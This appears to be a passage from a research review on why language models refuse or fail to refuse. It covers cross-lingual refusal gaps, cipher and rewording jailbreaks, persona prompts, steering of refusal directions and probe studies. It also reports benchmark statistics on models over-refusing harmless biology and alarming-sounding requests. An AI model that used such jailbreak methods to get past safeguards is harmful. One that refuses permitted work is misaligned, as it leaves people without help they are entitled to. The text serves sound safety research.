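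| Both means shifted down, lower threshold | −1.35 | 1.65 | 0.45 | 88% | 4% | 0.98 |

In the low-resource language, the model refuses only 44% of harmful requests, although a randomly chosen harmful request still scores higher than a harmless one 88% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 restores the refusals, but the model then also refuses a third of harmless requests. It does so because the signal has weakened, bringing the harmful scores closer to the harmless ones. If both sets of scores had fallen by the same 1.35, as in the last row, the signal would be as strong as before, and a new threshold would restore the original refusal rates for both kinds of request.

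Adding the direction to the activations works much like lowering the threshold. Since v has length 1, adding λv raises every score by λ. Aziz and colleagues found that this restored many refusals in low-resource languages, though it took a larger λ than in high-resource ones. The restored refusals alone are weak evidence that a model recognises harm, because Arditi and colleagues showed that adding such a direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests.

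Aziz and colleagues therefore added the direction only when a simple classifier, working from the model's own activations, labelled a request harmful, and removed it when the classifier labelled the request harmless. They trained the classifier on high-resource languages and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. Refusal of harmful requests in low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose only from about 10% to 12.7%. This closed roughly half of the gap in refusals of harmful requests between high- and low-resource languages.

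The remaining failures had different causes in different models. In Gemma, 94% of them were harmful requests that the classifier had labelled harmless, so the signal was too weak or the threshold still wrong. In Qwen, the classifier had labelled 68% of them harmful, but the model did not refuse even with the direction added. In Amharic, an extreme case for Qwen, the classifier caught 84% of harmful requests, yet 52% of all harmful requests were caught and still not refused. Some of these may have been incoherent responses, which the judge counted as failures to refuse.

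A miscalibrated threshold is thus a good explanation for part of the gap. Aziz and colleagues go further and conclude that the gap exists more because these models fail to act on information about harmfulness than because they lack it. Their results better support their weaker claim that a complete absence of this information cannot explain many of the failures.

### Does the remaining signal track harm?

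The AUC results depend heavily on which harmless requests researchers choose. Aziz and colleagues drew theirs from Alpaca, the general instruction collection, whose requests differ from harmful ones in topic and vocabulary as well as in harm. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, repeated this kind of comparison and then replaced both sets with XSTest, where harmless and harmful questions look alike. Request length alone gave an AUC of 0.69 in the Alpaca comparison but only 0.53, close to chance, in XSTest.

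A classifier trained on the English activations of Qwen2.5-7B was applied to nine other languages. The table gives its AUC for English and six of the nine.

| Language | Harmless requests from Alpaca | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Vietnamese | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 |

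A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, gave similar results. In Amharic, the signal separates harmful requests from unrelated harmless ones almost perfectly, but it is barely better than guessing when the harmless ones sound harmful. So in the lowest-resource languages, much of what Aziz and colleagues measured could be a response to alarming topics and words. Resetting a threshold on such a signal can still restore refusals, but the model would then refuse many harmless requests that sound harmful.

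Translation errors could account for some of the drop. XSTest's pairs differ by only a few words, and many of the harmless questions are idioms or puns, so one badly translated word can erase the difference between a harmless question and its harmful counterpart. Balani and Panda measured translation quality by translating the requests back into English and calculating their character overlap with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored about the same, but the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu, compared with 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. Poor translation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though an overall overlap score could miss a single mistranslated word that changes a request's meaning.

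Weak understanding is a more plausible cause. Models split text in some languages into many small pieces, or tokens, and Qwen needed about eight tokens in Telugu for each English word. Languages with more tokens per word tended to lose more separation, though Hindi kept most of its separation despite needing more than five. Once Balani and Panda controlled for tokens per word and translation quality, a language's resource level no longer had a statistically significant effect, but nine languages were too few to tell which factor mattered.

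Native speakers corrected the translations used by Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, which makes poor translation less of a concern. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in several open models and measured how much of the English signal each language retained:

retained share = (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English)

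Each r is the difference-of-means vector for one language. In the invented example, the low-resource language retains 1.65 / 3.0 = 55%. Oppong and colleagues found less than 10% in nearly every case, and sometimes a negative share; the exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Rewriting the requests to suit the local culture made little difference. On the example's scale, 10% would put the harmful mean at 0.3 and the AUC at only 0.58.

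This is hard to reconcile with the high AUCs in the other two studies. For Swahili in Qwen2.5, for instance, Oppong and colleagues report a retained share of about −1%, while Balani and Panda report an AUC of 0.99 in the easier comparison. The studies used different requests and layers, and Balani and Panda trained a classifier instead of taking a difference of means. Any of these differences could explain the conflict. Oppong and colleagues also examined activations without checking whether the models refused, so their figures don't measure how many refusals were lost.

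Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, compares the internal signal with behaviour in a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. The model failed to refuse 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Internally, harmful and harmless requests formed less distinct clusters in Belarusian than in English, and the clusters were hardly distinct in Bashkir and Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction cut the failures to 1% in Belarusian but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Belarusian is closely related to Russian, a high-resource language, which may help the model understand it. The results suggest that a threshold adjustment is enough only in languages the model represents fairly well.

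Separate moderation systems have a similar weakness. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five of them, including two guard models, on hateful messages and harmless look-alikes in eleven languages. They measured how well each system ranked hateful messages above harmless ones. Changing a system's threshold for flagging messages does not change this ranking, so it cannot fix a poor one. In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the ranking fell short of a native speaker's accuracy. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet.

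### Ciphers and other encodings

Encoding removes the visible words more thoroughly than translation does, but an encoded request tests refusal only if the model can decode it. In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) had people check whether responses to encoded requests were natural and relevant. With one cipher, 94% of GPT-4's sampled responses passed and none of GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. GPT-4 gave unsafe responses to 73% of crime-related requests in that cipher, and GPT-3.5 Turbo looks safer only because it couldn't read the requests.

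The prompts in this study also contained examples of harmful answers, which could have lowered refusals even without encoding. With a similar prompt but no encoding, GPT-4 still gave unsafe responses to 71% of the requests. When Yuan, Jiao and colleagues replaced the harmful examples with harmless ones, the unsafe rate fell to 1% for unencoded text and to 2%, 26% and 40% for three encodings that GPT-4 could read. So hiding the words mattered for two of the three encodings, but much less than the original figures suggest. Refusals can also survive encoding. Claude 2 gave relevant responses to 96% of requests in one encoding, and none of its responses were unsafe.

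A recent retest includes the harmless requests that such studies usually omit. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same themes. They presented the requests in plain text and again with letters replaced by look-alike characters. In the second case, they told the models that the text was encoded. All four models could decode this text well. The table shows their refusal rates.

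| Model | Plain text, harmful | Plain text, harmless | Encoded, harmful | Encoded, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

All four models still refused harmful requests after encoding. But with the first encoding, Llama refused harmless requests just as often, so its refusals no longer depended on harm. With the second, it refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones, so it still distinguished between them to some extent.

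The effect of encoding on Llama came mostly from the prompt around the request. When the researchers kept the announcement of an encoding but left the request in plain text, Llama refused 83% of harmless requests, up from 10%. This is strong evidence that Llama was responding to a format cue, because the requests had not changed. Reasonable wariness of disguised text, which few ordinary users send, can't explain these refusals, since nothing was disguised. Qwen refused only 12% of harmless requests in the same condition, so refusal training does not inevitably make a model respond to this cue.

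Zhang, Xu and colleagues also tested Tülu at three stages of its training. The gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from the first stage to the last by 25 points in plain text and 26 points in encoded text, mainly because it refused fewer harmless requests. Further training therefore improved its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones as much in encoded text as in plain text, which would be surprising if training had only changed how the model responds to familiar words. At the last stage, the gap was still 34 points smaller in encoded text than in plain text.

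## When harm and alarming words are varied separately, which one does refusal follow?

Refusal followed harm more closely than individual alarming words in the two experiments that best separate the two. Neither separates them completely, because harmful requests differ from harmless ones in more than the alarming words on any list.

Most comparisons of harmful and harmless requests change both things at once. Let H be 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, let W be 1 if the request contains alarming words and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose that

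log(odds of refusal) = a + b·H + c·W

If every harmful request contains alarming words and no harmless one does, H always equals W, and we can estimate only the sum b + c. To estimate b and c separately, we need harmful requests without alarming words and harmless requests with them, ideally given to the same model and scored the same way.

### Four groups of requests

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) ran this test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. It used four groups of 120 requests, which were harmful or harmless, with or without alarming words. Kwon pre-registered the design, including the word list and the labels. The list covered eight subjects, including violence, drugs and fraud. Harmful requests came from AdvBench and counted as alarming if they contained at least one listed word. The alarming harmless requests came from XSTest and the plain harmless ones from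 Alpaca. The table shows refusal rates.

| | Alarming wording | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless | 59% | 8% |

Among plainly worded requests, the refusal rate was 92 percentage points higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones. Alarming wording raised the rate by 51 points for harmless requests but did not raise it for harmful ones. If the listed words were the only surface cues, these results would rule out the strong version of the surface-cue account, which predicts similar refusal rates for plainly worded requests whether or not they are harmful.

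Kwon's regression gives b = 5.12 for harm and c = 2.20 for alarming wording. In this model, harm multiplies the odds of refusal by about 167 (e^5.12), and alarming wording multiplies them by about 9 (e^2.20). For a request that would otherwise be refused half the time, alarming wording raises the refusal rate to 90%, and harm raises it to 99.4%.

The figure of 167 is not a reliable measure of the size of harm's effect, however. The model refused all 240 harmful requests, so an ordinary regression would keep fitting better as b grew and would never settle on a finite value. The reported b of 5.12 probably reflects a penalty on large coefficients, which some statistical software applies by default. Such a penalty would shrink c too. In the harmless groups alone, alarming wording raises the odds of refusal from 0.087 to 1.44, a factor of about 17 instead of the 9 implied by c.

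The perfect refusal rate also creates a ceiling effect. Dividing the odds by 9 lowers a refusal rate of 50% to 10%, but lowers a rate of 99.9% only to 99.1%. Alarming words could therefore affect the odds of refusal substantially and still make no visible difference among requests the model is almost certain to refuse.

Kwon repeated the test on SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less often, to avoid a ceiling effect. The model refused 66% of harmful requests with listed words, 59% of harmful requests without them, and 12% of harmless requests with alarming words. The coefficients were 2.83 for harm and 0.55 for wording, which multiply the odds of refusal by about 17 and 1.7. Harm again had the larger effect, but the effect of wording is uncertain. With 120 requests per group, the 7-point difference between harmful requests with and without listed words is compatible with anything from a 5-point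 effect in the opposite direction to a 19-point effect in the expected one.

### What the four groups leave open

Kwon describes the comparison between the two harmful groups as stripping out trigger words, but the groups contain different requests rather than the same requests with and without those words. The groups may therefore differ in topic or severity as well as vocabulary.

The harmless groups differ even more because they come from different data sets, so Kwon treats the wording coefficient as an upper bound. The meaning of "alarming" is also inconsistent. Only 54 harmless requests contained a listed word, so Kwon drew the 120 requests in the harmless, alarming group from all of XSTest's harmless questions. At least 66 of them must have contained no listed word.

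Kwon bases the conclusion that harm matters most on the two AdvBench groups, since they share a source. Those groups show that Qwen doesn't need a listed word to refuse, but not that harm caused the refusals, because both groups are harmful. The evidence for harm as the cause comes from comparing AdvBench with XSTest and Alpaca, which also differ from AdvBench in style. A model that had learned to refuse blunt commands like those in AdvBench would produce the same top row. The study also has a single author, and both models have fewer than 2 billion parameters.

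### The same task with a different target

*RefusalBench* reduces the problem of mixed sources by using 47 matched triples of protein-design prompts. The prompts in each triple set nearly the same task but involve different proteins. In one triple, the task is to design a molecule that binds to a human growth-factor receptor, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a bacterial toxin.

Fixed rules assign each target to a tier. Harmless targets are human proteins with no biosecurity flag. Borderline targets come from organisms that require high-containment laboratories or that the World Health Organization lists as priority pathogens. Dual-use targets include toxins and proteins from organisms on the US government's list of "select agents", which are subject to special controls.

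The researchers gave the prompts to 19 models in May 2026, five times each, and a panel of other language models judged the responses. The refusal rate was 20.0% for harmless targets, 33.6% for borderline ones and 41.8% for dual-use ones. Across all the prompts, individual models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6.

An overall refusal rate doesn't show whether a model refuses the right prompts. *RefusalBench* therefore uses Youden's J, a measure from medical testing:

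J = (refusal rate for dual-use prompts) − (refusal rate for harmless prompts)

Grok 4.20 refused 81.7% of dual-use prompts and 3.0% of harmless ones, so its J is 0.817 − 0.030 = 0.787. A model scores 1 if it refuses every dual-use prompt and no harmless ones, and 0 if it refuses everything or nothing.

The table shows eight of the models. Its last column gives results for a separate set of 15 openly harmful prompts.

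| Model | Harmless refused | Dual-use refused | J | Openly harmful refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 100% | 0.68 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 42.1% | 0.38 | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 96.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 100% |
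| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 | 1.3% |

Grok ranks first by J but only seventh by overall refusal rate. Kimi refuses most often, and its refusal rate barely differs between the tiers. GPT-5.5 unusually refused a slightly smaller share of borderline prompts (51.9%) than of harmless ones. The 92% refusal rate given earlier for Opus 4.7 on harmless prompts comes from a subset of 12.

A low J isn't necessarily a fault. The dual-use prompts keep a legitimate research setting, and a molecule that binds to a toxin might be useful in a treatment, so a model's answer may reflect a reasonable inference that the person has a good purpose. J measures whether refusals follow the target's official classification, which is only a rough guide to how harmful an answer would be.

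### Target names are words too

Changing the protein also changes the prompt's wording. The dual-use prompt in the triple above calls its target a toxin and includes the label "select agent". A model that refused whenever a prompt contained such terms would get a high J without judging harm. The researchers checked that no technical keyword appeared in only one tier, but the prompts still have to name their targets. They acknowledge that they can't rule out a keyword explanation without testing paraphrases or deleting words.

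Some of the results suggest that the models do more than check a list of forbidden names. The four Claude models refused 10% of structure-prediction prompts about harmless human proteins and 84% of enzyme-design prompts about such proteins. For borderline targets, they refused every prompt in seven of the eight kinds of task, but only 35% of those asking for data-analysis scripts. The task clearly mattered as well as the target. But the task is also expressed in words, so "design" could trigger refusal just as "toxin" could.

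The 15 openly harmful prompts provide better evidence. They draw on the same pool of dual-use targets but ask for something that serves a harmful purpose, with no mention of treatment or defence. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17% of the dual-use research prompts and 96% of the openly harmful ones. The Chinese model GLM-5 refused 9% and 73%. Both sets name dangerous targets, so the names alone are unlikely to explain the difference. The models responded either to the stated purpose or to the words used to state it.

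GPT-5.4 Mini showed the opposite pattern, refusing 42% of the dual-use research prompts and only 11% of the openly harmful ones. Scoring could explain part of this difference, because the researchers used a phrase-matching rule for the openly harmful prompts but counted evasive answers as refusals for the research prompts. Even so, the model directly declined 27% of the research prompts, so its refusals don't seem to track harm very well.

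### Filters in front of the model

A second confound is that a benchmark may record a refusal when a provider's filter, not the model, has blocked the request. All of the Claude refusals on the openly harmful prompts were returned as content-filter blocks, as were the great majority in a follow-up test of 36 of the main prompts under four system prompts. Claude Opus 4.7's refusal rate varied by only 5.6 points across those system prompts, while Amazon Nova Pro's rose from 0% to 87% when the system prompt told it to refuse if in doubt. A filter largely unaffected by the system prompt would explain the stable Claude results.

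The one exception was that Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused more harmless prompts (62%, up from 42%) when the system prompt said that the user was a credentialed researcher doing legitimate work. A model that judged intent well should have refused fewer. The test used only 12 harmless prompts, so the rise may not be typical, and either the filter or the model could have caused it.

Filters also make refusal rates unstable over time. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 398 risky and 144 harmless biology prompts, and counted a provider's blocks as refusals. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested in May 2026 and again in July, its refusal rate on the risky prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its results on the harmless prompts changed by no more than about 2 points. Almost all of the July refusals came from the provider's interface, whereas none had in May.

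On those figures, Youden's J would rise by roughly 0.28, which would be a large improvement in the service but not evidence about the model's own training. For the same reason, the fall in J from 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.23 for Opus 4.7 in *RefusalBench* could reflect a stricter filter. Rankings can also change quickly. Grok 4.20, which had the highest J in May, refused 80.2% of risky prompts in the first run by Marshall and colleagues and 68.0% in the second.

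Results varied among the models other than Claude. Grok's refusals followed the risk tier closely in May, Kimi's hardly did, and several models refused almost nothing in any tier. Here too, the results seem to depend heavily on the developer.

### Why a full rewrite has a much larger effect

Kwon found a difference of 0 or 7 points between harmful requests with and without listed words. Golchin and Wetter also started from AdvBench, and their full rewrite raised mean harmful compliance from 3.86% to 87.54%. The model family doesn't explain the contrast, since compliance rose from 4% to 92% in their test of Qwen2.5-7B, a larger relative of Kwon's main model.

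The most likely explanation is that the two studies removed very different amounts of evidence. A request without a listed word can still state its harmful aim openly, as Kwon's examples about property damage and a financial crime do. Golchin and Wetter class the phrase for the financial crime, which Kwon counts as clean, as a triggering cue. They also count phrases made entirely of neutral words as cues, such as those about not getting caught. Xue and colleagues found that refusal triggers can include ordinary ways of asking for help, which no list of alarming words would contain.

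One model could produce both results. Suppose it refuses any request with at least three signs of harm, such as a violent verb, a named victim or a wish to avoid detection. If a harmful request contains six signs, deleting one leaves five, so the model still refuses. Deleting five leaves one, so it answers. The same rule can therefore make wording look irrelevant when one sign is deleted and decisive when five are.

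This also fits the synonym swaps by Zhang and colleagues, where replacing a single word reduced refusals. Harmless prompts that sound harmful are more likely to lie near the refusal threshold, where one cue can change whether the model refuses, while blatant AdvBench requests lie far above it.

The rewrite's invented settings may also explain part of its effect. The outcome measures differ as well, because Kwon counted refusals while Golchin and Wetter counted harmful answers.

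The six signs in the threshold example could be surface cues that the model adds up or evidence from which it infers what the person wants. Either way, the model would still refuse when one word is removed and answer when nearly all the signs are, so the example doesn't settle whether it responds to cues or to harm. The two explanations differ in how the model would represent a fully rewritten request that it answers. If it refuses because it infers harm, it should no longer represent that request as harmful. But it could still represent the harm and answer anyway if refusal depends on cues that are partly separate from that judgement.

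## Does a model that fails to refuse still recognise the harm?

Several open models often still represent a request as harmful when they fail to refuse it, though this depends on how the request was reworded. Some rewordings lower the internal signal for refusal but not the one for harm, while others lower the harm signal itself. Researchers measure these signals with probes, which are directions or simple classifiers fitted to a model's activations. Like refusal training, a probe can learn surface cues.

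### From one direction to two

The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 could represent harm, the decision to decline, or alarming vocabulary. Other researchers often assumed that it represented harm. If it does, a model that answers a harmful request has failed to recognise the request as harmful.

Zhao and colleagues tested the assumption on chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They had noticed that models refused far fewer harmful requests without the closing markers that a chat program adds after the user's text. A model has already read the whole request when it reaches those markers, so some of the processing that produces a refusal must happen there. So they compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt.

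They used plainly worded requests and took two reference groups, the harmful requests that a model refused and the harmless ones that it answered. Any other request, with activations h, then gets a score

Δ(h) = cos(h, μ_refused harmful) − cos(h, μ_answered harmless)

where μ is the mean activation of a reference group and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A positive score means that the request resembles the refused harmful ones more closely. The informative cases are the model's mistakes, because in those harm and refusal come apart.

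| Where the activations come from | Harmful requests the model answered | Harmless requests the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the instruction | Closer to the harmful group | Closer to the harmless group |
| Last token of the whole prompt | Closer to the harmless group | Closer to the harmful group |

Among the neighbouring tokens, only the last token of the instruction sorted both kinds of mistake by harm in all the models.

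The model seems to recognise harm and then decide partly separately whether to refuse. But Zhao and colleagues point out that the clusters could also mean that the activations at the end of the prompt hold a second, mistaken judgement of harm, which the model acts on.

### The steering experiment

To decide between these readings, Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction from the models' activations at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from those at the end of the prompt. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers could not distinguish the two by counting refusals. They needed a task in which recognising harm and producing refusal wording would lead to different answers.

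The test adds a question after each request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. "No" normally signals a refusal, but here it means the model judges the request harmless.

| Request | Unmodified answer | Change to the harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
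| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The most important result is in the bottom right cell, where adding the refusal direction to a harmful request changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", meaning that the request is harmless. If the direction represented harm, the answer should have stayed "Certainly". Zhao and colleagues, replying to a reader's question about this test, described the direction as shallow because it brings out words of refusal and may not represent a decision to decline. The harmfulness direction isn't tied to one kind of word, since it leads to refusals in ordinary prompts and to "Certainly" in this test.

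This is good evidence that harm and refusal are separate, but much weaker evidence that the harmfulness direction represents harm rather than alarming wording. A direction that represented alarming wording would presumably also change the answer from "No" to "Certainly".

Zhao and colleagues also report that the two directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. That number is weak evidence that the directions represent separate features. Kwon found a similarly low value for harm and refusal directions, concluded that refusal depends on a separate feature, and later withdrew the conclusion. Kwon's requests came from XSTest, where harm and refusal diverge mostly because models refuse harmless questions that sound alarming. The refusal direction therefore partly represented alarming wording, which lowered its similarity to the harm direction.

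Under the strong version of the surface-cue account, a signal for harm has no influence on refusal. The steering experiment counts against this, because adding the harmfulness direction causes refusals. If that direction represents harm even in part, the strong version is false for these models.

Refusal may involve more than one signal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that directions for safety refusals resemble one another more than they resemble directions for declining an unclear request or one beyond the model's abilities. Adding any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, but several components of refusal remained after directions were removed. A model with a low reading on one refusal direction may therefore still have some tendency to refuse.

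### What rewording does to each signal

Zhao and colleagues next scored harmful requests disguised with added strings of characters, persuasive language or prompt templates. The refusal score was negative overall, but the harmfulness score stayed high for some of the disguises. In Qwen2, a detector the researchers built on the harmfulness signal still flagged 75% of the persuasive versions that had got past the model's refusals. The model therefore appears to have recognised the harm in most of these cases and answered anyway, while in the other quarter it seems not to have recognised the harm.

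In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether different kinds of rewording affect different signals. They computed both directions from 300 harmful AdvBench requests and 300 harmless ones, then used them to measure harmful requests that had drawn an answer. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B at layer 27, where the two directions are most distinct.

| Version of the request | Harmfulness signal, end of instruction | Refusal signal, end of prompt | Harmfulness signal during the answer |
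|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | High | High | High |
| Set inside a persona | High | Low | High |
| Rewritten in other words | Lower than for harmless requests | High | High |
| Presented as computer code | Low | Low | Moderate |

Each row has a different implication for the surface-cue account. With a persona prompt, the model recognised the harm but did not refuse. Missing cues can't easily explain this, because a persona prompt usually contains the original request, including its alarming words. Competing objectives explain it better, since the prompt also instructs the model to play a part. One could still fit the result to the surface-cue account by treating the persona as a cue for compliance, but the account would then no longer be about cues that go with harm.

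The results for reworded requests match the account's prediction. The harm signal fell below its level for ordinary harmless requests, so the new wording apparently kept the model from recognising the harm. Chua and colleagues think this happens because the reworded requests resemble educational or safety-conscious ones. This is a difficulty for all rewording studies, since a good judge of intent would also lower its estimate of harm for a request that looks educational.

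The code format suppressed both the harm signal and the refusal signal, and the probes' readings were much like those for harmless requests. This is close to mismatched generalization, since the model can follow a request in this form, but neither its recognition of harm nor its refusal seems to extend to it. Translation into low-resource languages is a milder case, in which Aziz and colleagues found the harm signal weaker but still present.

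The model answered the rewritten requests even though their refusal signal was high. Chua and colleagues say that successful rewordings suppress one signal or the other, but Arditi and colleagues showed that a strong enough refusal direction makes a model refuse any request. Either the signal was too weak to have that effect, or refusal needs something else that this direction doesn't measure.

The pattern was also less clear in Qwen2.5-7B. At the end of the prompt, requests with a persona and reworded requests both had moderate to high readings on both signals, but the model still answered them. In a comparison of five model families, harm and refusal separated most clearly at the prompt in Llama and Gemma, and overlapped more in Mistral and Qwen. The results in the Llama table may therefore not apply as well to other language models.

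Earlier work suggested that failure to recognise harm only partly explains why models give harmful answers. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that successful rewordings lowered the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction in most of the models it tested. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B. But poems and distracting material, which tended to lower the signal most, did not have the highest harmful-compliance rates. If failure to recognise harm were the main cause, one would expect the rewordings that lower the signal most to produce harmful answers most often.

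*Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* (2026) reports that adding neutral instructions to a prompt made models of various types and sizes refuse harmful goals less often. These instructions remove neither the alarming words nor the harm, so a model that refuses because of either should refuse about as often as before. In Qwen3-1.7B, the added instructions also seem to have shifted how the activations represent refusal. This is another result that the competing-objectives account predicts and the surface-cue account does not.

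### Recognition during the answer and after fine-tuning

The last column of the Llama table covers the model's own answer. Chua and colleagues averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of harmful and harmless answers and took the difference as a second harmfulness direction. Reworded harmful requests had looked harmless at the end of the instruction, but once the model began answering, they scored as high on this second direction as plainly worded ones. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while producing it, even when it missed the harm in the request.

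That may be right, but by then the text the model is processing includes the harmful answer. Even if rewriting removed the alarming words from the request, the answer could contain them, and a probe that detected only those words would show the same recovery. Chua and colleagues also plotted each kind of request at the token where its signal peaked, which favours high readings.

Fine-tuning also separates recognition from refusal, by changing the model rather than the requests. Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful instructions and found that this had little effect on the internal signal for harm. The models' activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. A model's willingness to answer a harmful request is therefore poor evidence that it no longer recognises the harm.

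Much of a model's ability to recognise harm may come from pretraining. In an exploratory study of the open model Olmo 3 7B, Maruyama and Pace took harmfulness directions from six points in its training and added them to the activations of the finished model. Directions from late in pretraining, before any refusal training, modestly shifted the refusal rate in the way expected. Directions from after pretraining had a much larger effect. Refusal training may have strengthened the link between harm and refusal. However, the model's activations also changed as a whole at that stage, which would make older directions fit the finished model less well.

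### Do the probes read harm or cues?

All of this assumes that the harmfulness direction measures harm, but it could instead measure alarming text. The harmfulness readings in the Llama table match what a detector of alarming text would give. They stay high when a persona is added, because the harmful request is still in place, and they fall when the alarming words are removed by rewriting or hidden in code. If the direction does measure alarming text, "the model recognised the harm" would mean only that those words were still there.

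The worry is well founded. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to separate harmful from harmless requests. On new requests from the same data sets, accuracy was above 98%. But a classifier that only counted words and short phrases, with no access to a language model, usually scored above 95%. On other data sets the probes collapsed. One trained on Llama-3.1-70B flagged 0.4% of AdvBench's harmful requests. (These figures use a fixed threshold, so they may make the loss look larger than an AUC would.)

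Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B still labelled 79% of the harmless versions of AdvBench requests as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased those versions without changing their harmless content, the share fell to 4%, so the probe was responding mostly to AdvBench's phrasing.

Maruyama and Pace's directions separated harmful requests in one collection from harmless ones in Alpaca with an AUC of about 0.9 when Olmo had barely begun training. A network with nearly random weights can't recognise harm, so the score must have come from differences in the text that even random weights preserve. When a language model reworded the test requests with different vocabulary, the early AUC dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8. The AUC on the reworded requests rose during training and was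 high in the finished model.

Kwon's probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B shows how the two influences can mix. The probe was trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, and its score ranges from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

| Requests | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Harmful, AdvBench | 0.97 |
| Harmful, XSTest | 0.49 |
| Harmless but alarming, XSTest | 0.21 |

Harmful questions in XSTest score 0.28 higher on the probe than harmless ones, while AdvBench's harmful requests score 0.48 higher than XSTest's harmful questions. Kwon concludes that the probe detects harm, and its AUC of 0.79 between XSTest's harmful and harmless questions partly supports that. But the data set's phrasing seems to affect the score more than harm does, unless AdvBench's requests are much more harmful than XSTest's. A new probe trained on several sources didn't solve the problem. It caught more harmful requests but also wrongly flagged 64% of XSTest's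 harmless ones, up from 12%.

The same weakness affects one of Kwon's results. The model refused 59% of the harmless but alarming-sounding requests, although their mean harm score was only about 0.23. This is weak evidence that the model recognised the requests as harmless and refused because of their wording, as the third prediction would lead us to expect, because the probe also gives low scores to harmful requests phrased like XSTest's.

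### Evidence that the signal is more than cues

This evidence does not show that models lack a representation of harm. Phrasing separates AdvBench from Alpaca almost perfectly, so a probe trained on them can rely on phrasing, just as a model can in refusal training. It can do so even if the activations also contain a better signal of harm. Wang and colleagues' results are therefore stronger evidence about how people train probes than about what models represent.

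Two findings from Zhao and colleagues suggest that the activations contain more than a response to alarming wording. Harmless requests that the models refused sat nearer to the harmless group at the end of the instruction. Such requests usually sound alarming, which is presumably why the models refused them, so a detector that responded only to alarming words should have put them with the harmful group. The second finding is that harmful requests the models answered landed on the harmful side. Unfamiliar phrasing could have lowered the scores of the refused harmless requests, as it did in Kwon's probe, but it wouldn't so easily explain this second result.

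Kwon applied a mild push towards compliance without changing the harmful requests themselves. The model refused 41 of 70 requests and answered 29. The probe's harm score predicted which requests the model refused, with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.72 depending on the layer. The number of alarming words and the length of the request predicted refusal no better than chance, with AUCs of 0.50 to 0.54. The sample is small, and the requests also differed in topic and severity.

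### A control that would answer the objection

A convincing test would train the probe on closely matched requests in which harm and alarming wording vary independently, and then score it on requests from a different source. It would also put harmless requests inside the same personas, rewritings and code as the harmful ones. With both controls, the probe could not identify harm from vocabulary or disguise alone. A word-counting classifier and an untrained copy of the network would be the baselines, because any distinction they can make requires no understanding of harm.

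If the model answered a disguised harmful request, but the probe still scored that request above its harmless twin in the same disguise, and by more than the baselines did, that would be good evidence that the model recognised the harm but did not refuse. A steering test would still be needed to show whether refusals depend on what the probe detects.

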